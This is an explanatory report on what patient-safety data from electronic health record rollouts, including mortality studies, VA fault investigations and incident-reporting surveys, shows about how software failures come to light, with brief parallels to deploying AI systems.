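# What patient-safety data from electronic record rollouts shows about catching failures in new AI deployments

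## What happens when a hospital switches on a new record system?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patient records and, usually, places and tracks orders. In the United States, adoption sped up after a 2009 law, the HITECH Act. Many hospitals have since changed systems again, replacing an ageing or home-made record with a commercial one. The day a site starts using a new system for real patients is called the go-live. On that day, and for a long while afterwards, staff run into faults that nobody caught in testing, and some of those faults hurt people. Because hospitals already had ways of reporting harm and researchers observed the rollouts, there is detailed evidence of how faults in new software come to light and how often they go unnoticed. Organisations now deploying AI systems face a similar problem, with a much shorter history to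 learn from.

### One drug order, from screen to bedside

An electronic health record (EHR) combines a patient's chart with other clinical features. *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists order entry, laboratory and imaging results, and links to medical devices. Clinicians use order entry to order drugs, tests and referrals by computer. A fault there can lead to the wrong treatment within minutes, so a drug order is a useful example to trace.

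On paper, the order passes through four stages. A clinician picks the drug, dose and frequency. A clerk or pharmacist reads the handwriting and transcribes it. A pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies and releases the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. According to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a classic study of hospital inpatients found about 90% of medication errors in the first two stages. Order entry helps most with those two, because the order reaches the pharmacy complete and legible. A 2013 meta-analysis that PSNet cites found prescribing errors 48% less likely with order entry than on paper. (That figure counts errors, most of which injure nobody.)

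Ordering drugs on a screen introduces new errors. A doctor can click the wrong item in a drop-down menu or overlook a default dose that doesn't suit the patient. At one clinic that PSNet describes, prescribers had to choose insulin from a list of similar-looking brand names and could easily pick the wrong type. In two intensive care units, physicians using the new system had to set the timing of each drug, which nurses and pharmacists had done before and were probably better placed to do. Medication safety improved overall in those units, but orders for the wrong patient, the wrong drug or the wrong time became more common.

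Problems further along the path tend to involve several people. Meeks, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns*, reviewed 100 completed investigations from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the health system for US military veterans. In one, a pharmacist approving an unusually large order for a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, entered the wrong amount. A dose warning appeared, but staff knew that this warning was often false, and the entry went through on an override. The nurse didn't know that the approved dose differed from the prescribed one, and gave the larger dose.

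Sometimes the connection between systems fails. Another VA patient, allergic to a class of blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors, came to an emergency department with high blood pressure. The allergy was on file at a different site, but a network problem blocked the check of other sites' allergy lists. The patient received an ACE inhibitor and then needed treatment for the allergic reaction.

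### From configuration to the later upgrades

The work starts with configuration, long before the system is switched on. Rinne, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Practices Supporting Electronic Health Record Transitions*, interviewed 42 people, mostly clinicians, at four US health systems that had recently moved to a product from Epic or Cerner, the two largest vendors supplying and maintaining record software for American hospitals. The vendor's product is a starting point, and one interviewee described going through every setting, down to the choices in each drop-down menu. Two hospitals that bought the same product can therefore end up with rather different systems and different faults.

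Hospitals face a dilemma over how far to customise a new record system. Staff at one site rebuilt a familiar way of working inside the new product and broke functions that the vendor had designed to work together. An interviewee there complained that the system was so customised that "even their help couldn't help us all the time". Elsewhere, vendor executives blamed system outages on the hospital's own changes. Anyone who asks for more time to get the configuration right also meets pressure to install the system, since the hospital gets no benefit until it does.

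The project team then migrates the data, copying histories, drug lists, allergies and appointments from the old system to the new one. Fields in the two systems rarely match one for one, and staff have no sign that an allergy record is missing until someone needs it.

Training usually happens in a classroom, and clinicians rarely praise it. Interviewees told Rinne and colleagues about rooms full of people all clicking the same button at the same time. *25 Years of Electronic Health Record Implementation Processes* (Finnegan and Mountford, 2025) cites research in which the most successful sessions took place within a few weeks of go-live. Even so, clinicians do much of their learning after training, while working with real patients.

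Some organisations switch everything on at once. Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this in November 2017 across four hospitals and more than two hundred clinics, replacing a home-grown record that its staff had used since 1996. *Using a custom mobile application for change management* (Threatt, Pirtle and colleagues, 2019) describes the phone app that the centre built to track the rollout. Other organisations go live at a quiet time. The emergency department in *Electronic medical record implementation in the emergency department in a low-resource country* did so on a Saturday, when fewer patients come in. All four health systems that Rinne and colleagues studied cut their clinic bookings around go-live, and staff at all four welcomed the reduction.

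Hospitals put extra help on the wards for the first few weeks, at considerable expense. Nurses in *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry*, a study of five community hospitals, recalled having experts on hand for almost a month. Some recalled that these experts were nurses from the regular rota, and that their hospital covered the gaps with overtime and floating staff.

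Faults continue after the extra help leaves. The VA had required its EHR nationwide since 1999, and the reports that Meeks and colleagues studied date from 2009 to 2013. Upgrades, other modifications and bad configuration accounted for 24 of the 100 investigations. During one update, someone accidentally changed a configuration file, and the EHR stopped communicating with the printers that label laboratory specimens. The printers had been there longer than any of the current support staff, who didn't immediately recognise the cause. It can also be difficult to tell users about changes. One hospital's managers announced them by email so often that users ignored some of the messages, according to the review *What engagement strategies are useful in facilitating the implementation*.

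### Who is there, and where problems go

Clinicians meet most of the problems first. They often turn to a super user, a member of the clinical staff with extra training to help colleagues with the new system. *A mixed methods study of how clinician 'super users' influence others* (Yuan, Bradley and Nembhard, 2015) followed 15 super users on two wards of a large academic hospital. Nurses preferred them to the vendor's contracted support staff, who could navigate the software but mostly had no clinical background. Super users also escalated problems. One took hard questions to a cross-departmental meeting because it might produce "a faster answer than the ticket".

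A ticket is a request for help or repair logged with an IT service desk. In the emergency department that opened on a Saturday, super users filed tickets online, ranked each from low to critical and attached screenshots. Vanderbilt's staff could file and track tickets in the phone app.

The patient-safety office separately receives incident reports. Staff file these, usually voluntarily, in a safety reporting system to describe errors, near misses or harm. The same event may lead to both a ticket about the software and an incident report about the patient. A nurse who finds a wrong dose on the screen might file either or both, or might just correct the dose without reporting it.

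The VA joined the two routes in 2005, when it set up an office for safety problems with its record software. A clinician usually reports a problem to local IT staff, who look into it and contact the national help desk if they need national support. Problems that affect patient safety then go to the office's analysts. They question whoever found the problem, read the logs and try to reproduce the fault in the live system with test patients, which takes about 30 days per incident. The VA must act at once if the risk score is high, for example by patching the software or warning users, but doesn't have to act if it is low. Of the 100 investigations, 14 scored high and 48 low. Few health care institutions had anything comparable when Meeks and colleagues wrote.

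A feedback channel is any route by which news of a problem reaches someone who could fix it. The service desk and the incident system are the official ones, but a super user mentioning a problem at a meeting also counts.

### Harm, near misses and the trouble with counting

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness. It needn't involve a mistake, since some patients react badly to the right drug at the right dose. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives the example of a nurse who hands one man's pills to the other patient in the room. The second patient sees that they aren't his and says so, but a confused patient might have swallowed them.

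Definitions of "near miss" differ. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), from the US military health system, limits the term to events that never reached the patient and puts those that did, but caused no harm, in a separate "no-harm event" category. The broader definition, used here, includes both. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) uses heparin, a blood thinner, to distinguish errors from harm. Both definitions count a wrong dose of heparin as a near miss if the pharmacist catches it, but only the broader one does if the patient receives it and is unharmed. Counts of near misses from two institutions may therefore not be comparable.

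The capture rate is the share of all problems of a given kind that a channel records. It is hard to calculate because it requires counting the problems that nobody recorded. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) notes that incident reports supply a numerator without a denominator, and that some hospitals celebrate a rise in reports as a sign of openness while others celebrate a fall as a sign of safety. Either interpretation could be right when the capture rate is unknown.

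### Notice, record, repair

A report helps only if someone notices the problem, someone records it, and someone repairs it. Each of these steps can fail while the others work, though people tend to group all three under "reporting".

In *Incident Reporting*, a commentary by a physician and health services researcher, Nuckols (2011) points out that clinicians often don't recognise errors. Nuckols puts the share of hospital errors and adverse events that reach reporting systems below 10%.

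Competent staff can cause faults to go unrecorded. Yuan and colleagues found super users inventing workarounds, which are ways of getting work done that depart from the system's intended procedure. Workarounds are often reasonable responses to poor design, as PSNet notes, but a nurse who has found a way past a fault has less reason to report it, so the fault stays in place for the next ward.

On repair, Nuckols writes that some nurses call the last stage of incident reporting a "black hole". A systematic review that went through about 2,000 studies of incident reporting found only 13 American systems with a published account of how they gave feedback, though hospitals may give more feedback than they write up. The diuretic overdose is better evidence that known faults can go unrepaired. Staff already knew that the dose warning was unreliable, but it was still going off wrongly on the day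 of the overdose.

### Why a failure rarely has one cause

It is hard to attribute that overdose to a single cause. The pharmacist mistyped, but people had learned from false alarms to disregard the warning, and the nurse had no prompt to compare the two amounts. *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, by Sittig and Singh, offers a way to describe such cases. "Sociotechnical" means that the software and the people around it form one system, and that failures arise from the combination. Their model has eight dimensions, which they describe as interdependent, with no order or ranking. Meeks and colleagues sorted the VA investigations by these dimensions, and one investigation could fall under several.

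| Dimension | What it covers | VA investigations involving it (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | The equipment and programs that run clinical applications | 76 |
| Clinical content | The text, numbers and images in those applications | 38 |
| Workflow and communication | The steps by which staff get care to the patient | 35 |
| Human–computer interface | Whatever users see, touch or hear | 29 |
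| People | Everyone who deals with the system, developers included | 20 |
| Internal organisation | Policies, procedures and culture | 6 |
| External rules | Regulations that help or hinder the rest | 2 |
| Measurement and monitoring | Checks on what the system does once in use | 1 |

Seventy of the 100 involved two or more dimensions, and seven involved four. This supports the general idea, but Sittig and Singh both co-wrote the VA study, and the coders began from their categories, so it is not an independent test of the model. Most clinicians' reports also went through IT staff, which probably inflates the top row. The bottom row is probably low because people report faults they run into but seldom report the lack of a check that would have found them.

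Much of this carries over to an organisation that deploys AI. It also takes a vendor's product, configures it locally, changes how its staff work and then meets failures that neither it nor the vendor foresaw. *Implementing artificial intelligence in Canadian primary care* already compares the barriers that patients, clinicians and health leaders raised with Sittig and Singh's model. Two differences limit the parallel. AI output can vary between runs on the same input, so an analyst who tries to reproduce a reported fault, as the VA's analysts do, may see nothing wrong. An AI error can also read as correct, whereas staff can easily tell when a label printer has stopped working.

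## Do more patients come to harm after a rollout, and do outcome figures show it in time?

Hospitals record deaths and readmissions whether or not anyone files a ticket or incident report, so comparing death rates before and after go-live might reveal that a new system is hurting patients even when staff have noticed nothing. Researchers have made that comparison many times since 2005, with results ranging from a death rate that more than doubled to one that fell by a fifth.

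### Two children's hospitals with the same software

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerized order entry throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether it had reduced deaths among children transferred there from other hospitals for specialist care. Of the 1,394 who arrived in the 13 months before the rollout, 39 died (2.80%), compared with 36 of the 548 who arrived in the five months after (6.57%). After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The children's mean age was nine months and 57% needed intensive care, according to ElectronicHealthcare's *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007).

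The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) describes the delays that Han and colleagues thought might be responsible. Staff couldn't order drugs for a child who was still on the way, because the system accepted orders only for registered patients. Once the child arrived, the doctor had to enter the orders without working order sets (bundles of the usual orders for a condition). A nurse then had to activate the orders, and the pharmacy had to process them, before anyone could give the drug. At times the system seemed to freeze. All of this kept doctors and nurses away from the bedside.

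Drug safety at the same hospital had apparently improved. An earlier study there, which *CODE PINK* also mentions, found significantly better figures for adverse drug events (injuries caused by drugs) after order entry began. That measure doesn't count children who die waiting for the right drug, so anyone who judged the Pittsburgh rollout by it would have called it a success.

A children's hospital in Seattle installed the same product about a year later. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared death rates in its 20-bed intensive care unit for the 13 months before and after go-live. Across 2,533 admissions, the rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that chance could explain. Only 284 of these patients had come from other hospitals, as all the Pittsburgh children had, and the death rate in this group fell from 9.6%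 to 6.29%. If half of the group was admitted in each period, about 14 died before go-live and 9 after. Numbers this small could hide a modest rise in mortality, but they are unlikely to hide a tripling of the odds of death.

Seattle's leaders talked to Pittsburgh's before they switched on their system. According to Del Beccaro and colleagues, they had order sets ready, kept emergency drugs outside the system and made sure staff still spoke face to face. The study's dates put Seattle's go-live in late 2003, two years before the Pittsburgh death rates were published, so Seattle got the useful warning from colleagues and not from published figures. Pittsburgh also traced the causes itself and reversed the rise in death rates, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*.

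The Pittsburgh and Seattle studies differed in more than how well the hospitals prepared. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) collected comments from seven specialists, who judged the two studies "almost non-comparable" because the designs and the rollouts differed so much. One study followed transferred children throughout a hospital for five months after the change, and the other followed all patients in one unit for 13 months. Preparation is still the most plausible explanation for much of the gap in results, because the changes Seattle made closely match the delays Pittsburgh had. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) replied to Han's paper that other hospitals had run into the same types of problem, so Pittsburgh was not unusually careless.

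### What else changed at go-live

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed at about the same time. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized*, a letter about the Pittsburgh study by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), lists other changes at the hospital. Drug dispensing had moved from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, nurses and doctors were further apart while orders were being written, and staff throughout the hospital had new roles. The rule against ordering before arrival was also a policy, even if the software enforced it. A hospital that wants to fix the problem needs to know which of these changes caused it, so that it can decide whether to change the software or move the pharmacy back.

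Seasonal differences can also distort outcome figures. The five months after Pittsburgh's go-live ran from October to March, when more children might be expected to die anyway. Han and colleagues still found the rise when they compared matched five-month periods, but they wrote that their design couldn't establish cause and effect.

Good results warrant the same caution. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford launched order entry in 2007, and Chris Longhurst and co-authors reported in 2010 that its death rate had then fallen by 20%. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true fall may have been close to nothing. The comparison period also went back to 2001, so care had years to improve for other reasons. The hospital's own announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality Associated With Physician* (2010), says other initiatives may have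 contributed, and California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds* lists changes to staffing and workflow among them. Like Seattle, Stanford had learned from children's hospitals that installed the product earlier.

A new record system can also change the data that researchers use to judge it. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied four English hospital trusts, one of which introduced an electronic record in March 2019. Among its patients with infections that can lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the estimated odds of death were 27% higher afterwards (confidence interval 0.6% to 60%). Honeyford and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in how staff coded diagnoses. That is believable because the group gained 43,046 patients in the 35 months before go-live and 67,064 in the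 11 months after, about a fivefold increase in the monthly rate, which is too large for an ordinary rise in infections. (The paper may also have the go-live date wrong.) If the new system changes which patients belong to a group, the group's death rate can change even if care does not.

### Comparisons with hospitals that didn't switch

A stronger design, called difference-in-differences, follows other hospitals over the same months and subtracts their change from the change at the hospitals that went live. This removes the effects of seasons, national trends and anything else that affects both groups equally, but it can't separate the effect of the software from that of another change made on the same day, such as moving the pharmacy.

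Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) compared 17 US hospitals that went live in 2011 or 2012 with 399 nearby hospitals, using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65. They compared 28,235 admissions in the 90 days before go-live with 26,453 in the 90 days after. Deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, just short of statistical significance (P=0.06), while readmissions fell from 19.9% to 19.0%. Neither change differed significantly from the change at the control hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR go-live does not adversely impact patient safety, new study finds* adds that hospitals with sicker patients and hospitals switching from paper records did no worse than the others.

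This study is the best evidence that go-lives don't usually kill large numbers of patients, but it is weaker evidence that they kill nobody. A simple before-and-after comparison of this size has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true rise of 0.4 percentage points, which would mean more than 100 extra deaths among those 26,453 admissions. Averaging across 17 hospitals could also hide serious trouble at one of them. Medicare data include hardly any children, so the study neither confirms nor refutes what happened in Pittsburgh.

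Results over several years are more favourable. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) covers US hospitals from 2008 to 2013. There were 3,249 hospitals in the study, according to *Health Affairs*, a page by its funder, the John A. Hartford Foundation. At the start, death rates were 0.11 percentage points higher for each function a hospital's record already had. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year, which at that pace would close the gap in about 15 months. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points per year. This figure fits poorly with the idea that every new function does harm before it does good, and the higher rates at the start may partly reflect which hospitals had adopted early.

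Other large studies mostly find that electronic records do not reduce survival in the long run and may improve it slightly. Lee, Kuo and Goodwin (2013), in *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals*, compared the two years before and after adoption at 708 hospitals and found slightly shorter stays and slightly fewer deaths. Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary*, pooled 42 studies and found the odds of death about 5% lower with electronic records. Only two of the 54 studies in their review, including Han's, reported a significant rise in deaths. But the pooled studies cover both whole record systems and single features such as alerts, and Bogale and colleagues warn that the early phase may bring no benefit or even an increase in deaths.

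Some of the apparent benefit comes from the kind of hospital that buys these systems. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) found that patients at hospitals with full electronic records had the lowest death rates before adjustment for differences between patients and between hospitals, but not after. *Digital solutions in acute medicine*, a review from June 2026, still describes the evidence on mortality as "inconsistent and contextual", but the gains in medication safety as well documented. PSNet also credits the move from paper with closer adherence to treatment guidelines. A hospital that avoided electronic records for fear of a bad rollout would give up those gains.

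### How many admissions it takes to detect a rise

Suppose that 3.0% of a hospital's inpatients die and that a new system pushes this to 3.3%, or one extra death in every 333 admissions. The usual formula for the number of admissions needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the death rates before and after. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting $z_{\beta}$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real change. With these numbers,

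$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0291 + 0.0319)}{0.003^2} \approx 53{,}000$$

The hospital needs about 53,000 admissions before go-live and another 53,000 after it. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of admissions needed. The table shows the results for larger rises at a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year.

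| Death rate after go-live (3.0% before) | Admissions needed in each period | Time needed after go-live | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 53,000 | 2.7 years | 160 |
| 3.6% | 13,900 | 8 months | 83 |
| 4.5% | 2,500 | 6 to 7 weeks | 38 |
| 6.0% | 750 | 2 weeks | 22 |

So a catastrophe can show up in death rates fairly quickly, but a 10% rise shows up only after about 160 people have died. Even that figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that nothing else affects the death rate in the meantime.

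The rise in deaths at Pittsburgh was big enough to catch early. About 110 transferred children arrived each month. At the old death rate about three of them would have died, but about seven did. If the deaths were spread evenly, a running count would have reached 14 after two months, when about six were expected. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 200 tries. But someone would have had to decide beforehand to count transferred children separately. Han and colleagues made the comparison in retrospect and published it in December 2005, more than three years after go-live. Barnett's paper came out about four years after the last go-live it covered.

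### Harm that an average hides

Many software faults affect few patients, and most of those patients survive. For example, a hypothetical fault that affects one admission in 500 and kills one in 50 of the patients affected would raise the hospital's death rate from 3.000% to 3.004%. Detecting that rise would take more than 280 million admissions in each period, so in practice nobody would detect it. Yet our hospital, with 20,000 admissions a year, would lose a patient to the fault roughly every 15 months.

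St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim, Norway, moved to a regional record system called Helseplattformen on 12 November 2022, according to Helse Midt-Norge (2026), the regional health authority. The city's care services also use it. An audit of those services, Konsek's *Helseplattformen i Trondheim kommune* (2024), found that medication incidents had increased since the system arrived. Tasks had vanished from home-care staff's work lists, and patients had received the wrong medicine. A death rate could easily stay level despite such failures, or despite the loss of orders at the VA's hospital in Spokane, Washington.

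Barnett and colleagues used PSI-90, a composite safety score that combines ten measures of hospital complications and should be more sensitive than death rates. It went from 10.5 to 11.4 events per 1,000 admissions, a change well within the range of chance. But its measures cover complications such as pressure ulcers and blood clots after surgery, and none counts wrong drugs or doses. PSI-90 could therefore stay the same even if there were many problems with order entry.

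*Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 40 publications on hospitals and clinics that replaced one electronic record with another. It too reports no link between a switch and PSI-90, but that finding comes from Barnett's Medicare study, so it isn't a second confirmation. Narrower measures did change. At one health system, drug-interaction alerts rose sixfold after the switch, then fell by 51% once staff had tailored them. Prescribing errors at Weill Cornell, an academic centre in New York, fell over the two years after go-live, although one type, unsafe abbreviations, rose first.

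The review's most thorough study tracked 41 measures every month for six and a half years at Intermountain, a US health system. Four hospitals and 39 clinics switched to the new record system, while two hospitals and ten clinics served as controls. The ten safety measures showed no common pattern across sites. Emergency department waits lengthened immediately and took up to a year to recover. Blood-pressure control among patients with diabetes worsened in all four regions with data, and only two regions returned to their earlier level, which took seven to 16 months. An annual average over all 41 measures would have shown very little of these changes.

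Staff reports gave the quickest signal in the review. At a large academic health system, reports about medication safety in children rose fivefold after go-live and returned to baseline three months later. An episode like that would just about fit within Barnett's 90-day window, but a death rate or PSI-90 score would probably not register it. Nobody can tell how much errors themselves rose without knowing what share of them staff report. The same doubt applies to the Finnish medication-error reports studied in *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* (Lindén-Lahti, Kivivuori and colleagues, 2022).

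## How many problems reach the incident reporting system?

*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of Swiss physicians. ("EMR", for electronic medical record, means the same as EHR here.) Of the 1,933 who completed it, 398 said something had happened in the past four weeks, while they were working in their record system, that they thought put a patient at risk. Only 32.2% of those 398 had filed an incident report, and 25.6% had contacted the IT department or the vendor. Some did both, so 49.7% had used neither official channel. About a third of the 398 had told only colleagues or supervisors, and 17.6% had told nobody.

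The paper reports that 23.9% of physicians had an incident, but 398 out of 1,933 is 20.6%. The published figure would be right if about 1,665 physicians answered the question, so roughly 270 probably skipped it.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. The invitation went to 20,245 members of a physicians' association, and fewer than one in ten completed the survey. Doctors who have had an incident, such as prescribing for the wrong patient, have more reason to answer questions about record software than doctors who haven't. If none of the nonrespondents had had an incident, the true share would be only 2%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how little the survey can establish about how common incidents are. The finding that half went unreported is more reliable because it covers only physicians who had an incident, but it could still be too high or too low. Respondents may report incidents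 more readily than their colleagues, or they may have given up on reporting and welcomed another outlet.

### Crashes get reported more often than mix-ups

Swiss doctors were much more likely to report some kinds of problems through official channels than others. Schwappach and colleagues sorted 385 incident descriptions into seven groups and gave reporting rates for five of them. The counts in the last column are calculated from those rates.

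| Kind of incident | Incidents described | Reached an official channel |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, outages and slow systems | 61 | 43 (70.5%) |
| Security and access | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
| Ordering, alerts and checks | 97 | 44 (45.4%) |
| Patient mix-ups | 65 | 24 (36.9%) |
| Usability and screen design | 84 | 25 (29.7%) |

Usability incidents outnumbered crashes and slowdowns by 84 to 61, but the official channels received reports of only 25 usability incidents, compared with 43 crashes and slowdowns. A hospital that set its priorities by official reports would fix crashes and slowdowns before confusing screens.

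When a system crashes, everyone can see it, nobody has to admit a mistake, and the IT department is the obvious place to call. Mix-ups are more awkward to report. One doctor in the survey searched for a patient, clicked on the name and later realised that the previous patient's record was still open. The doctor may well have felt careless, even though the software allowed the error. Another doctor missed a 6:50 a.m. order because the display started at 7:00, and the patient received an overdose.

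Products also fail in different ways. Patient mix-ups made up 23.1% of the incidents from users of a system called Phoenix but 4.7% of those from Epic users, who complained more about usability. Two hospitals with the same number of incidents could therefore file quite different numbers of reports.

### Errors that nobody noticed

The Swiss survey could count only incidents that a doctor noticed and still remembered. Studies that start from all the harm that reviewers can find in patients' records show that a much smaller share is reported. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) cites evaluations in which voluntary reporting identified only 2% to 8% of harmful events. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016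 review which found that voluntary reports pick up about 4% of the adverse events found with trigger tools, which search records for clues to harm and flag them for clinicians to review.

Two Australian studies show whether staff missed the unreported errors or noticed them without reporting them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney and found 12,567 prescribing errors. They looked for signs in the records that staff had noticed each error, then searched the incident system for a matching report. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, used the same method on 7,785 records from two children's hospitals. Both studies cover medication errors of every cause, so the reporting rate for software faults may be higher or lower.

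| Prescribing errors that could have caused harm | Westbrook and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Found at audit | 539 | 2,224 |
| Noticed by staff | 118 (22%) | 580 (26%) |
| Reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Reported, as a share of those noticed | 6% | 4% |

Staff missed about three-quarters of these errors and reported only about one in twenty of those they noticed. In two studies of errors in giving drugs, nobody filed an incident report about any of the errors that observers saw. In one study, observers in Sydney watched 180 nurses give 7,451 drugs and saw at least one error in 27.4% of cases. About one administration in ten contained an error that could have harmed the patient, according to Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. In the other study, at the children's hospitals, observers counted 2,883 errors, of which 903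 were potentially serious and 144 harmed a child.

Unnoticed errors explain only part of the gap between the Swiss and Australian figures. If they explained all of it, staff in Sydney would have reported about a third of the errors they noticed, as the Swiss doctors did, but they reported only 6%. The rest of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as noticing. A pharmacist who corrects a dose has noticed an error, and an auditor can see the correction in the record. Four weeks later, the pharmacist might not remember it, let alone call it an incident that put a patient at risk. The Swiss question therefore picked out the events that people took most seriously, which they are also most likely to report.

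The data from the children's hospitals offers some support for this. Forty of the prescribing errors there harmed a patient. Staff noticed seven of them and reported four. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that staff often report an error once they know it has hurt someone, and that most harmful errors go unreported because nobody notices them.

Low capture rates also delay the first warning. If each error has a 1.3% chance of leading to a report, as in Sydney, the chance of at least one report after $k$ errors is

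$$1 - (1 - 0.013)^k$$

A fault would have to cause about 53 potentially harmful errors for a 50% chance of at least one report, and about 230 for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that every error is equally likely to be reported, which the Swiss figures contradict. A fault that looks like a user's slip could take far longer to surface than one that crashes the system, which would surface almost at once. Even then, one report may not be enough, because the reader has to recognise it as a sign of a wider fault.

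### Why people don't file, and why reports get lost

Some failures leave no sign on the screen. In an interview for *EHR-related errors soar but few harm patients* (O'Reilly, 2013), Scot Silverstein, a consultant in medical informatics at Drexel University, said that a practising doctor can hardly tell when data are missing from a record or an alert has failed to appear.

People who notice a problem have reasons not to report it. Reports take time, which doctors have complained about for decades, and filing one can look like an accusation. *Navigating safety in practice* (2026), a study of home care in three Norwegian municipalities, describes a nurse who preferred to speak directly to the colleagues involved rather than file reports against them, because some might take a report personally. Speaking to a colleague may well stop that person from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't fix a screen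 design that makes the same mistake easy for everyone else.

Staff in the Norwegian study also hesitated to report problems because they expected no follow-up. One Swiss doctor had reported a problem to both the incident system and the software's support team, "but no response or improvement followed". Others said the hospital discouraged any criticism of the record system.

Even a filed report may never be counted as a software problem. Sparnon and Marella (2012), in *The Role of the Electronic Health Record in Patient Safety Events*, searched Pennsylvania's statewide reporting system for reports that involved electronic records. They found 3,099 from June 2004 to May 2012. Staff had filed 81% of these as medication errors and only seven under equipment. The search could find a report only if its text contained a product name or a word such as "EHR" or "default". If a nurse picked the wrong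 drug from a badly designed list and reported only the wrong drug, the search would miss the report.

The state's reporting rules kept other problems out of the study. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report, but a hospital can pass on only what its staff choose to tell it. Many hospitals classify a computer or network failure as an "infrastructure failure", and those reports go to the state's health department, where Sparnon and Marella couldn't see them. Computer and network failures, which Swiss doctors reported most reliably, are therefore the most likely to be missing from the Pennsylvania study.

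A Finnish study gives a rough idea of how much a keyword search can miss. For *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues, 2021), experts read every incident report, except psychiatric ones, from 12 specialties at a university hospital. In the six months before the hospital began replacing its record system, 82 of 575 reports (14%) involved the old system. In Pennsylvania, the keyword search found 1,142 such reports in 2011. Acute care facilities filed 228,835 reports in all that year, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which puts the share at 0.5%. Part of the difference must be real, because the Finnish hospital had worked without paper since 2007, while many in Pennsylvania were still converting. But a gap of nearly thirtyfold suggests that the search also missed many of Pennsylvania's software problems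 because they were recorded in other terms.

### Learning what kinds of failure occur

Although incident reports are bad for counting problems, they are good for finding out how things go wrong. A detailed report of one event can expose a fault even if nobody reported 99 similar events.

The VA's detailed investigations are the best example. Meeks and colleagues drew their 100 investigations from 344 reported incidents, and 94 of the 100 fell into four groups. In 36, the screen didn't show users what they needed. For example, users had to check several screens to see which drugs a patient was on. Another 24 followed upgrades, other changes or bad configuration. In 17, data went wrong while passing between two parts of the system. A doctor could open one patient's chart beside another patient's X-ray and assume they belonged together.

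The remaining 17 involved what Meeks and colleagues call hidden dependencies, where one part of the system unexpectedly affects another. At one hospital, staff admitted a patient but temporarily placed them in an outpatient unit. When the patient moved to a regular ward, the software dropped some drugs from the active list because doctors had ordered them under outpatient status. At another, a bulk order for blood products overwhelmed the program that checks compatibility, and the blood bank couldn't enter any further orders. Until then, nobody knew that all the blood bank's work depended on that program. An outcome figure probably couldn't have revealed either fault, and testers would have found them only by thinking of the right combination of events in advance.

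Faults like these were still turning up years after the VA's go-live. Kinlay, Zheng and Burke (2024) found a similar pattern in *An analysis of incident reports related to electronic medication management*, which compared reports from different stages of a rollout at three hospitals. They traced errors to the software's design, users' unfamiliarity with it, and conditions such as running paper and electronic records side by side. The errors persisted over time, so a hospital can't assume that practice will eliminate them. But new users seem to have more trouble. In the Swiss survey, 42.6% of the physicians with an incident had used their system for less than a year, compared with 27.3% of respondents overall.

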